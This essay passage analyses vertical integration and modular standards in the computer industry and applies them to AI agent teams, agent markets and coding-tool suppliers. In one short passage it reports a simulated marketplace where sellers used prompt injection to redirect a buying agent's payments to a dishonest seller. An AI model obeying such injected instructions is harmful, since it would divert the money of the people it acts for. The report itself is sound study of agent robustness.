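In American manufacturing, vertical integration fell while many industries became more concentrated. The computer industry went through both changes, and the connection between them is easier to see there. In 1980 its leading companies made most of what they sold, from chips to software. By the mid-1990s specialists accounted for most of the industry's value, and two of them dominated their markets, Intel in processors and Microsoft in operating systems. Standard interfaces, fixed rules for how the parts of a computer connect and exchange data, made both changes possible.

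### IBM's modular computers

In the early 1960s, computer companies designed each new machine from scratch, and customers' existing programs often would not run on it. Harvard's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) describes how IBM responded with System/360, the first modular family of computers. Its processors, storage devices and programs all followed one set of rules, so a customer could replace one part and keep the rest. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark call these "design rules" in their book *Design Rules*. The rules specify what each part must do for the others and leave its internal workings to its designer.

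IBM intended to make all the parts itself, but by the early 1970s other companies were selling storage and memory devices that plugged into IBM's machines, always more cheaply than IBM and often with better performance. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) describes why IBM couldn't keep them out. Where a designer can divide a product cleanly, little has to pass between the two sides, so transaction costs are low. A newcomer needs to make only one part instead of a whole computer. IBM could not patent most of its design rules, and many employees knew them. It sued some of the newcomers for stealing trade secrets and mostly won, but the damages were small and many of the companies survived.

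Modular design also makes having many suppliers more useful. In an example from Baldwin, engineers redesign four parts of a computer, and each new version is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If the parts depend on one another, the customer must take all four or none. The new machine is then better only when at least three parts improve, and the option to buy it is worth $15 on average. If the parts are modular, the customer can take only the improved ones, and the option is worth $40 on average.

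Now suppose five companies try. If each redesigns the whole machine, the best of the five is worth on average about $45 more than the old one. If each redesigns every part and customers can mix parts from different companies, the average gain is about $78. Customers therefore want outside suppliers to enter, especially when nobody knows which design will work. But the example leaves out the cost of writing the rules and testing the combinations. Baldwin also warns that a modular design can fail if designers divide a product before they understand how its parts affect one another.

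Baldwin recalls that two workstation makers, Sun and Apollo, both bought key components from other companies. Sun drove Apollo out of most of the market, largely because Sun's design was more modular.

### The IBM PC

In 1980, IBM gave a small team in Florida one year to make a personal computer. The team could not meet that deadline through IBM's usual internal suppliers, according to Langlois (2021), in *Disintermediation*, so it asked for bids on every part and let IBM's own divisions bid too. IBM plants won the contracts for the keyboard and some of the board assembly. Tandon supplied most of the disk drives, Zenith the power supply, Epson the printer and Intel the processor. Microsoft provided the operating system for a lump sum and kept the right to license it to other computer makers.

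The PC took 26% of the personal computer market by 1983. IBM's only legal protection against copies was its copyright on a small program, the BIOS, that linked the operating system to the hardware. Compaq and others soon wrote programs that did the same job without infringing the copyright. By 1986 more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold came from other companies.

IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new line of machines that used a proprietary bus, the set of connections through which add-on parts communicate with the processor. Buyers avoided the new bus because it did not work with all their existing products, and nine rival manufacturers agreed on their own standard the following year. IBM had set the original standard but could not change it alone once customers could buy compatible machines from other companies.

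In Langlois's account, IBM's PC division at first behaved like an independent start-up but could not go on doing so, because other divisions insisted that the PC fit in with IBM's larger computers. The proprietary bus came out of that demand. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses IBM and Microsoft to examine why dominant firms often fail to dominate the next technology. This problem bears on the argument that AI agents would remove the limits to firm size, because IBM's divisions disagreed about which business to protect, and perfectly obedient staff would not have settled that disagreement.

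The PC was unusual among microcomputers in coming from a large company. Langlois (1992) argues in *External Economies and Economic Progress* that the early microcomputer industry grew through skills spread across a network of specialised firms instead of inside large organisations. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied thirty years of the industry in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* and concluded that the important competition was between sets of compatible products, not between firms. New sets first served new kinds of customer and only later took business from the established ones. Hobbyists bought the first microcomputers, for example, and IBM did not see these machines as a threat to its mainframes.

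Stock-market values show how much the industry shifted from integrated companies to specialists. Baldwin reports that in 1985 IBM alone accounted for more than half of the industry's value, and the next four companies were also integrated. By 1995 specialists held about three-quarters of the value, and the three most valuable companies were Microsoft, a much smaller IBM, and Intel. Stock prices reflect expected profits, so these figures overstate the shift in sales if investors expected specialists to earn more per dollar of sales. The shift toward specialists is still clear, and by 2000 none of the largest companies was fully integrated.

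### Why some layers had one winner

The companies that assembled PCs competed hard. Copeland's *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption* found that PC makers adopted new technology more often than Apple, replaced their models sooner and cut prices faster during a model's life. Apple was the only maker of its kind of computer, and in the paper's model this difference in competition is the main reason PC makers moved faster.

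Operating systems and processors consolidated instead, for reasons that reinforced one another. The first was fixed cost. Langlois reports that Microsoft spent $150 million writing Windows NT. To recover that much, a company would need $150 per copy if it sold one million copies, but only $3 if it sold 50 million. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the larger seller can charge less. Assemblers have much smaller fixed costs and must pay for the parts in every machine, so a large assembler has less of an advantage.

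Network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, widened the gap. Programmers wrote first for the operating system with the most users, and buyers chose the one with the most programs. Microsoft's low early price helped start this process. Its system cost PC buyers $60, a third of the price of the cheapest alternative.

The third reason was control of an interface. Every PC program used Microsoft's operating system and Intel's set of processor instructions, so neither company was easy to replace. A PC assembler that raised its prices, however, lost customers to others that used the same parts. IBM had at first required Intel to let other companies make its processor, but in the mid-1980s Intel concluded that it had created its own competition and stopped licensing its designs. AMD was then its only serious competitor in compatible processors. Langlois, following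 Baldwin, concludes that in a modular industry a company can earn unusually high profits only by controlling a part that has no good substitute.

In transaction-cost terms, the PC standard ended one kind of hold-up and produced another. Disk-drive makers no longer depended on a single computer maker, but PC assemblers and software developers now had investments that would lose much of their value without Windows and Intel's instruction set.

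### From one layer to the next

Owning one layer makes it easier to enter the layer above. Microsoft knew its interfaces before outside programmers did and could change them. It could also include a new program with Windows at almost no extra cost. Customers may gain from the owner's entry if it removes a second monopolist's markup or makes the parts work better together. But the owner may also enter the next layer to protect its position in the first.

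Microsoft's campaign against Netscape in the 1990s was an example of this. Netscape's browser ran on several operating systems, and programmers could in time have written applications for the browser instead of Windows. Microsoft included its own browser with Windows and restricted how PC makers could promote Netscape's. American courts ruled in 2000 and 2001 that some of these tactics had illegally protected Microsoft's monopoly.

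The European Commission dealt with a related move by Microsoft into office servers, the computers that handle sign-ins, shared files and printing for a group of PCs. Only Microsoft's servers could use every feature of Windows PCs, because Microsoft did not fully disclose the protocols involved. In March 2004 the Commission ordered it to provide complete and accurate documentation of those protocols within 120 days, on reasonable terms, to any company that wanted to make competing servers. The order did not require Microsoft to disclose its source code.

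Microsoft complied slowly. The Commission fined it €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documentation and €899 million in 2008 for charging too much for it. A court later reduced the second fine to €860 million. Microsoft lost its appeal against the original decision in September 2007 and then agreed to provide the documentation for a single payment of €10,000. The developers of Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows PCs, accepted the offer that December. Five years later they released a version that could manage sign-ins for a network of Windows PCs.

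The remedy did let a rival connect, but that version of Samba came almost nine years after the order. By then, Microsoft still led the market for office servers, and many companies had begun to move their files and email to cloud services. A rule on interoperability is easier to enforce when the documentation already exists and a neutral body maintains it, as the Linux Foundation now does for MCP and A2A.

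### A simulation of competing protocols

A standard that nobody owns can also become the only one in its layer. Georgia Tech divides the internet into six layers, from applications such as the Firefox browser at the top to physical connections such as telephone lines at the bottom. The top and bottom layers have many protocols, but the transport layer has only two, and the network layer below it has one, the Internet Protocol (IP). Klein and Wieczorek base their hourglass forecast for agents on a comparison with this shape.

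Akhshabi and Dovrolis, in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, simulated how it could arise. In each run they started with ten layers of ten protocols and added new ones at random, round after round, under these rules:

- A protocol uses some of the protocols in the layer directly below it, chosen at random. Protocols near the bottom are general, so almost everything above uses them. Protocols near the top are specialised and have few users.
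- A protocol's value is the total value of the protocols that use it. Those in the top layer each have a value of 1.
- A protocol has a competitor if another one in its layer serves at least 60% of the same users.
- A protocol may die in each round if a competitor is worth more. If *r* is its value divided by that of its strongest competitor, the probability is e^(−*r*/(1−*r*)). When a protocol dies, any that relied on it alone die too.

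A protocol worth half as much as its strongest competitor therefore has a 37% chance of dying in each round. If it is worth 90% as much, the chance is about one in 8,000.

In most of the 1,000 runs, the middle layers narrowed within a few rounds while the top and bottom kept growing. Protocols near the top rarely have enough users in common to compete. A protocol with two users competes only with others that serve both. Protocols near the bottom compete with nearly all their neighbours, but few die out because they have almost the same users and so almost the same value.

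Luck makes the most difference in the middle, where each protocol has roughly an even chance of gaining each potential user. Some protocols gain many more users than others and overlap with enough of their neighbours to kill them. One protocol in the narrowest layer usually lasted for more than half the run, while 90% of the others in that layer died within 20 rounds. When Akhshabi and Dovrolis assumed that heavy losses in a layer made new protocols less likely to enter it, the survivor became practically impossible to replace.

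The surviving protocol was often not the best. In a version where protocols differed in quality, the longest-lasting one in the middle was in the lower half for quality in about 30% of runs. The few protocols that lasted alongside it either had almost the same users, and so almost the same value, or served mostly different users and did not compete with it. The transport protocols TCP and UDP have coexisted for decades because they serve different users, with TCP suited to applications that need reliable delivery and UDP to those that don't.

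The simulation shows that a few simple rules are enough to produce an hourglass, but not that these rules produced the internet's hourglass. One reviewer objected that Akhshabi and Dovrolis already knew what result their model had to produce. Others thought there was only one network protocol because a worldwide network needs only one system of addresses. *Architectural innovation* (2012) points out that the model includes users' incentives only indirectly.

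The model contains protocols but no companies, and Akhshabi and Dovrolis say it may be the wrong tool for studying the economics of deploying a protocol. IP beat its rivals, yet no company owns it, and thousands of companies sell equipment and services that use it. Windows beat its rivals in much the same way, but Microsoft owned it. One surviving standard in a layer therefore leads to one dominant firm only if somebody can control who uses the standard or on what terms.

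### Where integrated designs returned

Modular design can forgo the savings that come from joining stages of production closely, which Baldwin illustrates with steel. In the nineteenth century, the blast furnace, the converter that turned iron into steel and the rolling mill were at first separate stages. Manufacturers later saved a great deal by passing the hot metal straight from one to the next. They could no longer change one stage without adjusting the others, but the savings outweighed the lost flexibility. Baldwin expects modular designs to do better when customers want variety and the technology is changing quickly, as it was in PCs.

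Apple moved in the opposite direction in 2020, when it began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with chips of its own design. In a laptop, the main processor, the graphics processor and the memory constantly exchange data, and moving data between separate components takes time and power. Apple put both processors on one chip with a shared pool of memory. Buyers could no longer add memory or choose another graphics processor, but they got longer battery life and more speed. A separate chip maker would have found this harder because it had to serve many computer makers with different designs.

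Apple also had advantages that few PC makers shared. It wrote its own operating system, so it could adapt the software to the chip and translate older programs. It sold enough phones and tablets with similar chips to spread the cost of designing them. But some of the improvement came from manufacturing rather than integration. The Taiwanese company TSMC made Apple's chips with a more advanced process than Intel then had, so comparing the old and new Macs cannot separate the effect of better design from that of better manufacturing.

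The large cloud providers did something similar. Google has used its own chips for AI since 2015, and Amazon introduced its own general-purpose server processor in 2018. Each company runs so much similar work in its own data centres that a chip made for that work pays for itself without outside sales. Designing the chip in-house also avoids a supplier's markup. A customer with a few hundred servers and many kinds of software has much less to gain.

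None of these companies integrated every stage. Apple, Google and Amazon have all relied on TSMC to manufacture their chips, and Apple and Amazon use processor instructions licensed from the British company Arm. The boundary between these companies and their suppliers moved but did not disappear, and chip manufacturing became one of the industry's most concentrated layers.

The boundaries between components can also disappear. As manufacturers fitted more circuits on each chip, they combined functions that different companies had sold as separate components. Baldwin notes that this worked against modularity even as falling chip prices encouraged it elsewhere. A general AI model that learns to do a specialist agent's job could have the same effect, because the work would no longer pass through an interface that another company could connect to.

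### When a shared standard produced many firms

Many firms survived in markets where they could use an interface without its owner's permission, entry was cheap, and customers could judge a part by plugging it in. Disk drives, add-on cards and complete PCs were such markets. Legal access was as important as technical access. Compaq could enter because it was legal to write a compatible BIOS, but Intel could use its intellectual property to exclude most companies that wanted to make compatible processors.

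One or two firms tended to dominate a layer of the industry when its product was expensive to design and cheap to copy, and when other people built up investments that depended on something the firm controlled. Modularity did not prevent this. It encouraged many companies to make PCs, which gave Microsoft and Intel more customers. Integrated designs won when the gains from making the parts work closely together outweighed the customer's freedom to choose each part, and when one firm sold enough to pay for the design.

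AI models have large fixed costs, as operating systems do, but they are less similar on the other points. Several companies offer models of similar quality, and an application that sends ordinary text to one model can often send it to another. Protocols such as MCP make switching even easier. Orchestrators may come closer to the position Microsoft held, because it would be hard to move specialists' investments and users' data from one orchestrator to another.

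## Experiments with teams and markets of agents

Economists had to infer the costs of coordinating truckers and computer makers from who owned what. AI researchers can measure some of these costs directly, by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

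- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides up the task and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages and debate until they settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning, so a team could not win simply by doing more thinking.

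### Where teams helped and where they hurt

The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how much better or worse two kinds of team did. The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in finance means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
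| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Decentralised teams did 9% better than a single agent on web research and 6% better on office tasks.

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts separately. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall. It then used much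 of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues measured the overhead of coordination in turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7 turns on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Turns rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled them. This growth is a little slower than the squared term in Klein and Wieczorek's formula for checking. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but it is based mostly on teams of four or fewer.

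By one measure, independent teams also amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because an orchestrator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. This measure estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, which is about 1.2 times as often. With the orchestrator's checks, centralised teams overlooked information they needed in 8% of cases, against 16% to 25% for single agents, but this only brought their overall success rate level with that of a single agent.

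Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and command-line tasks. It is shakier than they suggest, because the data come from only six benchmarks, and the coefficient that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for this. If the rule holds, teams will stop helping on more of today's tasks as models improve, and companies will have less reason to split those tasks among specialist agents, whoever owns the agents.

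Two smaller results bear on who might profit from orchestration. On web research, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, for all three model families. This fits Klein and Wieczorek's expectation that orchestration will become a cheap commodity. Mixing models from different companies brought little benefit. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, and decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher.

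### Later tests

Studies in 2026 mostly found that one agent could match a team unless the team had been carefully designed for the task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that design agent teams automatically with simply asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. The simple method usually beat the automatic teams, which cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which teams helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of the systems, GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, so using the team was in effect asking the same model several times.

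Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that ought to suit a team. Each question gives a month of share prices and a list of investors' trades, and asks which investor reached a profit target first or last. The automatic teams again gained little for their cost. But the researchers also designed a team by hand, in which one agent put the question into a fixed format. Ordinary software then sent each investor's case to one agent that extracted the relevant prices and another that did the arithmetic, and compared the results. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 96.5% at about the same cost as asking five times. A weaker model improved from 26.1% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o did not benefit.

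This design resembles IBM's rules for System/360 because somebody who understood the problem decided in advance what each part had to pass to the next. The strongest model gained the most from specialisation, which suggests that better models do not always make it pointless. Once such a design exists, a company could run every part itself or buy some of them.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers a reason why one agent often beats a team on questions that require several linked facts. When one agent summarises its findings for another, the summary cannot contain more information than the original and usually contains less. A single agent therefore did as well as a team or better with the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument assumes that an agent uses everything it has read. A team could catch up if a single agent lost track of a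 very long record, as models do with hundreds of tool descriptions.

Other results depend on the model or the difficulty of the task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent with a pair in which one planned and the other carried out the plan. In one set of results, the single agent completed 78.7% of business tasks and the pair 78.8%, but the pair cost more. The pair helped most on harder tasks, because the planner examined the system before either agent changed anything. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which tests agents on writing software with a proof that it works, dividing the job into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better with one agent working in sequence.

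There is also evidence that teams can do better than a single model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, repeatedly asking one model scored at most 68.7%. Within the same range of compute, agents that debated reached 70.0%, and a system that passed answers through several layers of different models reached 71.4%. The gains are small, and the test doesn't require agents to use tools or change anything.

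*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent used 100 tokens and a team of eight used 400, each of the eight would use only 50, but the application would cost four times as much.

### An auction among specialists

These teams follow a plan that a person or an orchestrator wrote. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plan with a market, inspired by Hayek's argument about prices. Each agent has a fixed bid, a stock of virtual money, written instructions and a condition for when it should act. At every step, the agents whose conditions match the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that finishes the task collects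 the reward.

Suppose three agents work on a question in turn, bidding 3, 5 and 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The first pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the second, so it gains 2. The second pays 5 and receives 8 from the third, so it gains 3. The third pays 8 and earns 10, so it gains 2. If the answer is wrong, the third loses 8 while the other two still profit. Agents therefore earn money by leaving the task in a state that another agent will pay to take over, even before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

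All the agents also pay rent from time to time, so those that rarely act run out of money. The system removes bankrupt agents, often replacing them with corrected versions, and makes slightly altered copies of the richest. It sets a newcomer's bid just above the highest rival bid in its first auction, so the newcomer always gets one chance to act. The bid then stays fixed.

On a finance benchmark, each specialist could use only one of four tools: a search of company filings, a web search, a web page reader, or a search of stored documents. After 30 practice questions, the group's score on 20 test questions rose from 45% to 60%. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%, and a group of agents that debated scored 50%. But the specialists' lead over the single agent was only three questions. In the comparison that averaged several runs, they scored 52.5%, a lead of one and a half questions.

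Qi and colleagues report that a group of agents running on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 43.9% in mathematics, compared with 51.9% for a single agent. In its best run, the group improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. The group did better at designing computer chips, where its designs scored about 9% better than those of a single agent using the same model.

Bidding also seems to have contributed less than replacing bad agents did. The average finance score fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without the auction, and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed agents. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the groups had only 10 to 17 agents, and that the researchers plan to compare them with a stronger single model on an equal computing budget. Until they do, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the market and how much from the extra practice and computing.

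### Why the generalist did not take over

An agent that could use every tool might win all the auctions and turn the market back into a single system. Qi and colleagues tested this by adding a generalist with all four tools to the finance group. Its copies multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th practice questions, but then only one generalist remained. The specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues didn't measure the share of auctions that each kind of agent won, so it is unclear how much of the work the specialists did.

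They attribute the result to the agents' instructions. The filings specialist learned a few precise rules, such as checking that a figure came from the right company and fiscal year. The generalist learned general advice about breaking questions into parts, covering every year, using consistent accounting definitions and comparing sources. It became more careful at everything but not especially good at any one step, so specialists could outbid it.

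This explanation depends partly on the experiment's use of a fixed underlying model, which meant that an agent could improve only through its written instructions. A better model might follow a much longer set of instructions, or look up the relevant part when it needed it. Developers could also train the model on the task, as Qi and colleagues suggest for future work. The generalist's instructions also allowed only one tool call per turn. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, a related benchmark, some of the strongest models did well by making many calls, sometimes several in one turn.

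The auction also handicaps a generalist in a way that a better model would not fix, because each agent has one fixed bid for every situation. Suppose a generalist always bids 7. It overpays by 3 when it wins a step worth 4, and a specialist that bids 9 outbids it on a step worth 10. The specialist's bid has to suit only one kind of step. Qi and colleagues tried letting the model choose bids, but fixed bids worked best in their tests. A real supplier can charge different prices for different jobs, so a general-purpose agent would not face this handicap in a real market.

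*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* found that generalists did better when agents had tight limits on their reasoning, and specialists did better when the limits were loose. Generalists were also better at coordination, while specialists with a few generalist go-betweens were better at negotiation. So prompt limits probably explain some of the generalist's failure in the finance test, but specialists may keep their advantage as models improve and these limits loosen.

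The specialists in "Economy of Minds" run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools, and one research team owns them all. A large company could use the same kind of auction to assign work among its own agents, which would then operate much like the semi-independent divisions Dai proposed.

### Agents that bargain for different people

A real market also has buyers and sellers with conflicting interests. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates one in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for competing businesses. The shopping agents could get close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

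This bias would reward sellers for speed and give power to whoever decides the order in which offers arrive. A buyer could reduce the problem by collecting offers for a minute and then shuffling them. Jwalapuram and colleagues found the same bias in an automated team too, where a checker running on GPT-4o chose the first answer on its list more than 45% of the time.

Manipulation is more specific to trade between strangers. The Microsoft researchers had some sellers use fake credentials, psychological pressure or prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message to take over the agent that reads it). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, while prompt injection could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller. These attacks are a form of the opportunism that Williamson assumed, and a buyer has to pay for protection against them. A company that buys from its own agents faces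 less risk if the agents share its goals.

AI agents can already trade well on behalf of people who trust each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for a week in December 2025 and made 186 deals. Every participant worked in the same San Francisco office and had $100 from the company to spend. A seller who cheated would have had to face the buyer at work, so the experiment is better evidence about whether agents can negotiate than about how hard it is to deal with strangers.

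### Large teams with one owner

The largest successes of agent teams in 2026 happened inside single companies. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the proof language Lean. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of Lean and proved more than 30,000 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used about 29,500.

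In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Scientific American, the original proof runs up to 15,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors. The agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

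Kim and colleagues expected reasoning to become too thinly spread in teams of more than three or four agents. Anthropic and Axiom ran teams about ten times as large. But Kim and colleagues held the total computing budget fixed, while a company can give each additional agent its own. Mathematics in Lean also divides unusually well, because a theorem's statement specifies exactly what an agent has to prove, and other agents can use the result without reading the proof. The computer does most of the checking, although a person still has to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intended. Dozens of agents negotiating a merger would have no comparable automatic check on their work.

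These projects show that one firm can coordinate dozens of agents with very few managers when the work is easy to specify and check. But such work is also easy to buy from outsiders. A buyer could post the statement of a theorem, accept a proof from a stranger and check it in Lean, without trusting the stranger. The human proof of the classification was itself a fragmented project, with mathematicians at many universities publishing their parts separately. The speed of Axiom's agents doesn't show that one owner is better, because the agents were translating a proof that people had already found.

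Experiments with teams measure the cost of dividing work among agents, which a company pays whether it owns the agents or hires them. Suppose one agent would do a job for $100, while a team of specialists would do it for $60 plus $30 for coordination, or $90 in total. If the specialists belong to other companies, the buyer may have to spend another $15 on finding them, agreeing terms and protecting itself, which raises the total to $105. But if those specialists charge $20 less because they serve many clients, the total falls to $85. The choice between owning and hiring depends on the $15 and the $20, which the experiments don't measure.

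A lab's own costs are also a poor guide for other companies. Anthropic can run its models without paying another company's markup, and its researchers know the models unusually well. A bank or a law firm would have to rent the agents at market prices and learn how to manage them. Testing whether this is worthwhile would mean giving the same job to the firm's own team and to outside suppliers, and counting the cost of contracts, checks and mistakes for both.

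## Coding agents: when the model supplier is also a rival

Companies already buy and sell coding agents on a large scale, so software development is a good place to check the theory against real contracts. SpaceX took over Cursor, one of the most popular coding tools, on August 14, 2026. Cursor earned $608 million between then and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites SpaceX's filings. That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. Cursor grew by offering developers models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own coding agents.

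### From the model to the developer

A coding agent combines a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to a developer's code. The harness chooses which files to show the model, carries out the edits and tests in the model's output, and sends back the results, repeating these steps until the job is done. Tool makers such as Cursor build the harness and the editor around it. They pay the model maker for the tokens the model reads and writes, and charge developers a subscription. A tool maker is therefore an orchestrator. It is also a platform, because it has the customers and the records of their work.

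A tool maker loses some of its investment in one model if it switches to another. One model may edit a file most reliably by giving the old passage and its replacement, and another by listing the changed lines, so the tool maker writes and tests separate instructions for each. A volume discount from one supplier doesn't apply to another's models. An evaluation made of sample jobs with automatic tests can grade any model, but the adjustments the tool maker made after months of grading one model mostly don't carry over.

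Caching gives an agent a reason to stay with one model during a job, but only briefly. The supplier stores a processed copy of text the model has already read and charges less when the model reads it again. Suppose an agent rereads 100,000 tokens of code at every step, at $5 per million tokens. The rereading costs 50 cents per step without caching, or 5 cents if the supplier charges a tenth of the price for stored text. Changing models halfway through means paying the full price once more, which adds 45 cents.

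The larger investments work with any model. They include the editor, the connections to companies' code, the customer accounts and the records of which suggestions developers accepted. Developers can also change tools fairly easily. 凤凰网 reports that the terminal version of Cursor's successor can import a developer's settings from Anthropic's Claude Code and continue conversations started there or in OpenAI's Codex. Asset specificity is therefore modest, so under Williamson's theory tool makers and model makers would have little reason to merge.

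But a tool maker can depend on a supplier without having made any specific investment. If developers insist on the best model and only one company sells it, the tool maker has to accept that company's terms, as PC assemblers had to accept Microsoft's. A long contract signed in advance protects a buyer against hold-up but not against this kind of market power, because the supplier would charge a high price in that contract too.

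### Model makers enter the tool market

Anthropic launched Claude Code in early 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI released Codex a few months later. Google followed with Antigravity. Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026, also became a competitor, with its Grok model and a coding program for the terminal, the text window where developers type commands.

Model makers that sell their own coding tools can undercut the independent tool makers that buy their models. Suppose a developer's monthly use costs $100 at the model maker's list price but only $30 to produce. An independent tool must charge more than $100 to make a profit, while the model maker can charge $60 and still earn $30. But the model maker would have earned $70 by selling the same tokens through the independent tool. The lower price is therefore worthwhile only if it attracts enough customers who would otherwise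 have used a rival's model, or if the model maker gains something besides the fee, such as data on how developers work.

Cursor responded by training its first coding model, Composer, which it released in the autumn of 2025. It advertised Composer as four times faster than models of similar ability, according to *Cursor introduces a new model built for agents*. Cursor later used more than twenty times as much reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. For Composer 2, it also continued pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and code. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made its own model a priority once terminal agents began to replace assistance inside an editor.

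Suppliers also began to choose which tools to serve. In June 2025, soon after news that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It could still get Claude from other companies that host the model, but not enough for its existing users. According to The Decoder (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity.

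OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the company instead. By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Because access returned so soon after the change of buyer, ownership probably mattered more than the capacity shortage, although Anthropic was also adding capacity at the time.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

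On April 21, 2026, Cursor announced that it would train its models in xAI's Colossus data centres because it had been "bottlenecked by compute". Under the agreement, SpaceX would either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026).

SpaceX announced in June that it would buy Cursor. Two months earlier it had praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", which WTOP (2026) considered a likely attraction. In July SpaceX released Grok 4.5, its first model trained with Cursor's help (Engadget, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The purchase took effect on August 14, and Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) ranks it among the largest technology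 takeovers ever.

Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

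The violation was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Cursor could supply unusually good material for this because its users' work produces a large, organised stream of answers about writing, reviewing and repairing code. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. However, SpaceX now owned both Cursor and a competing model.

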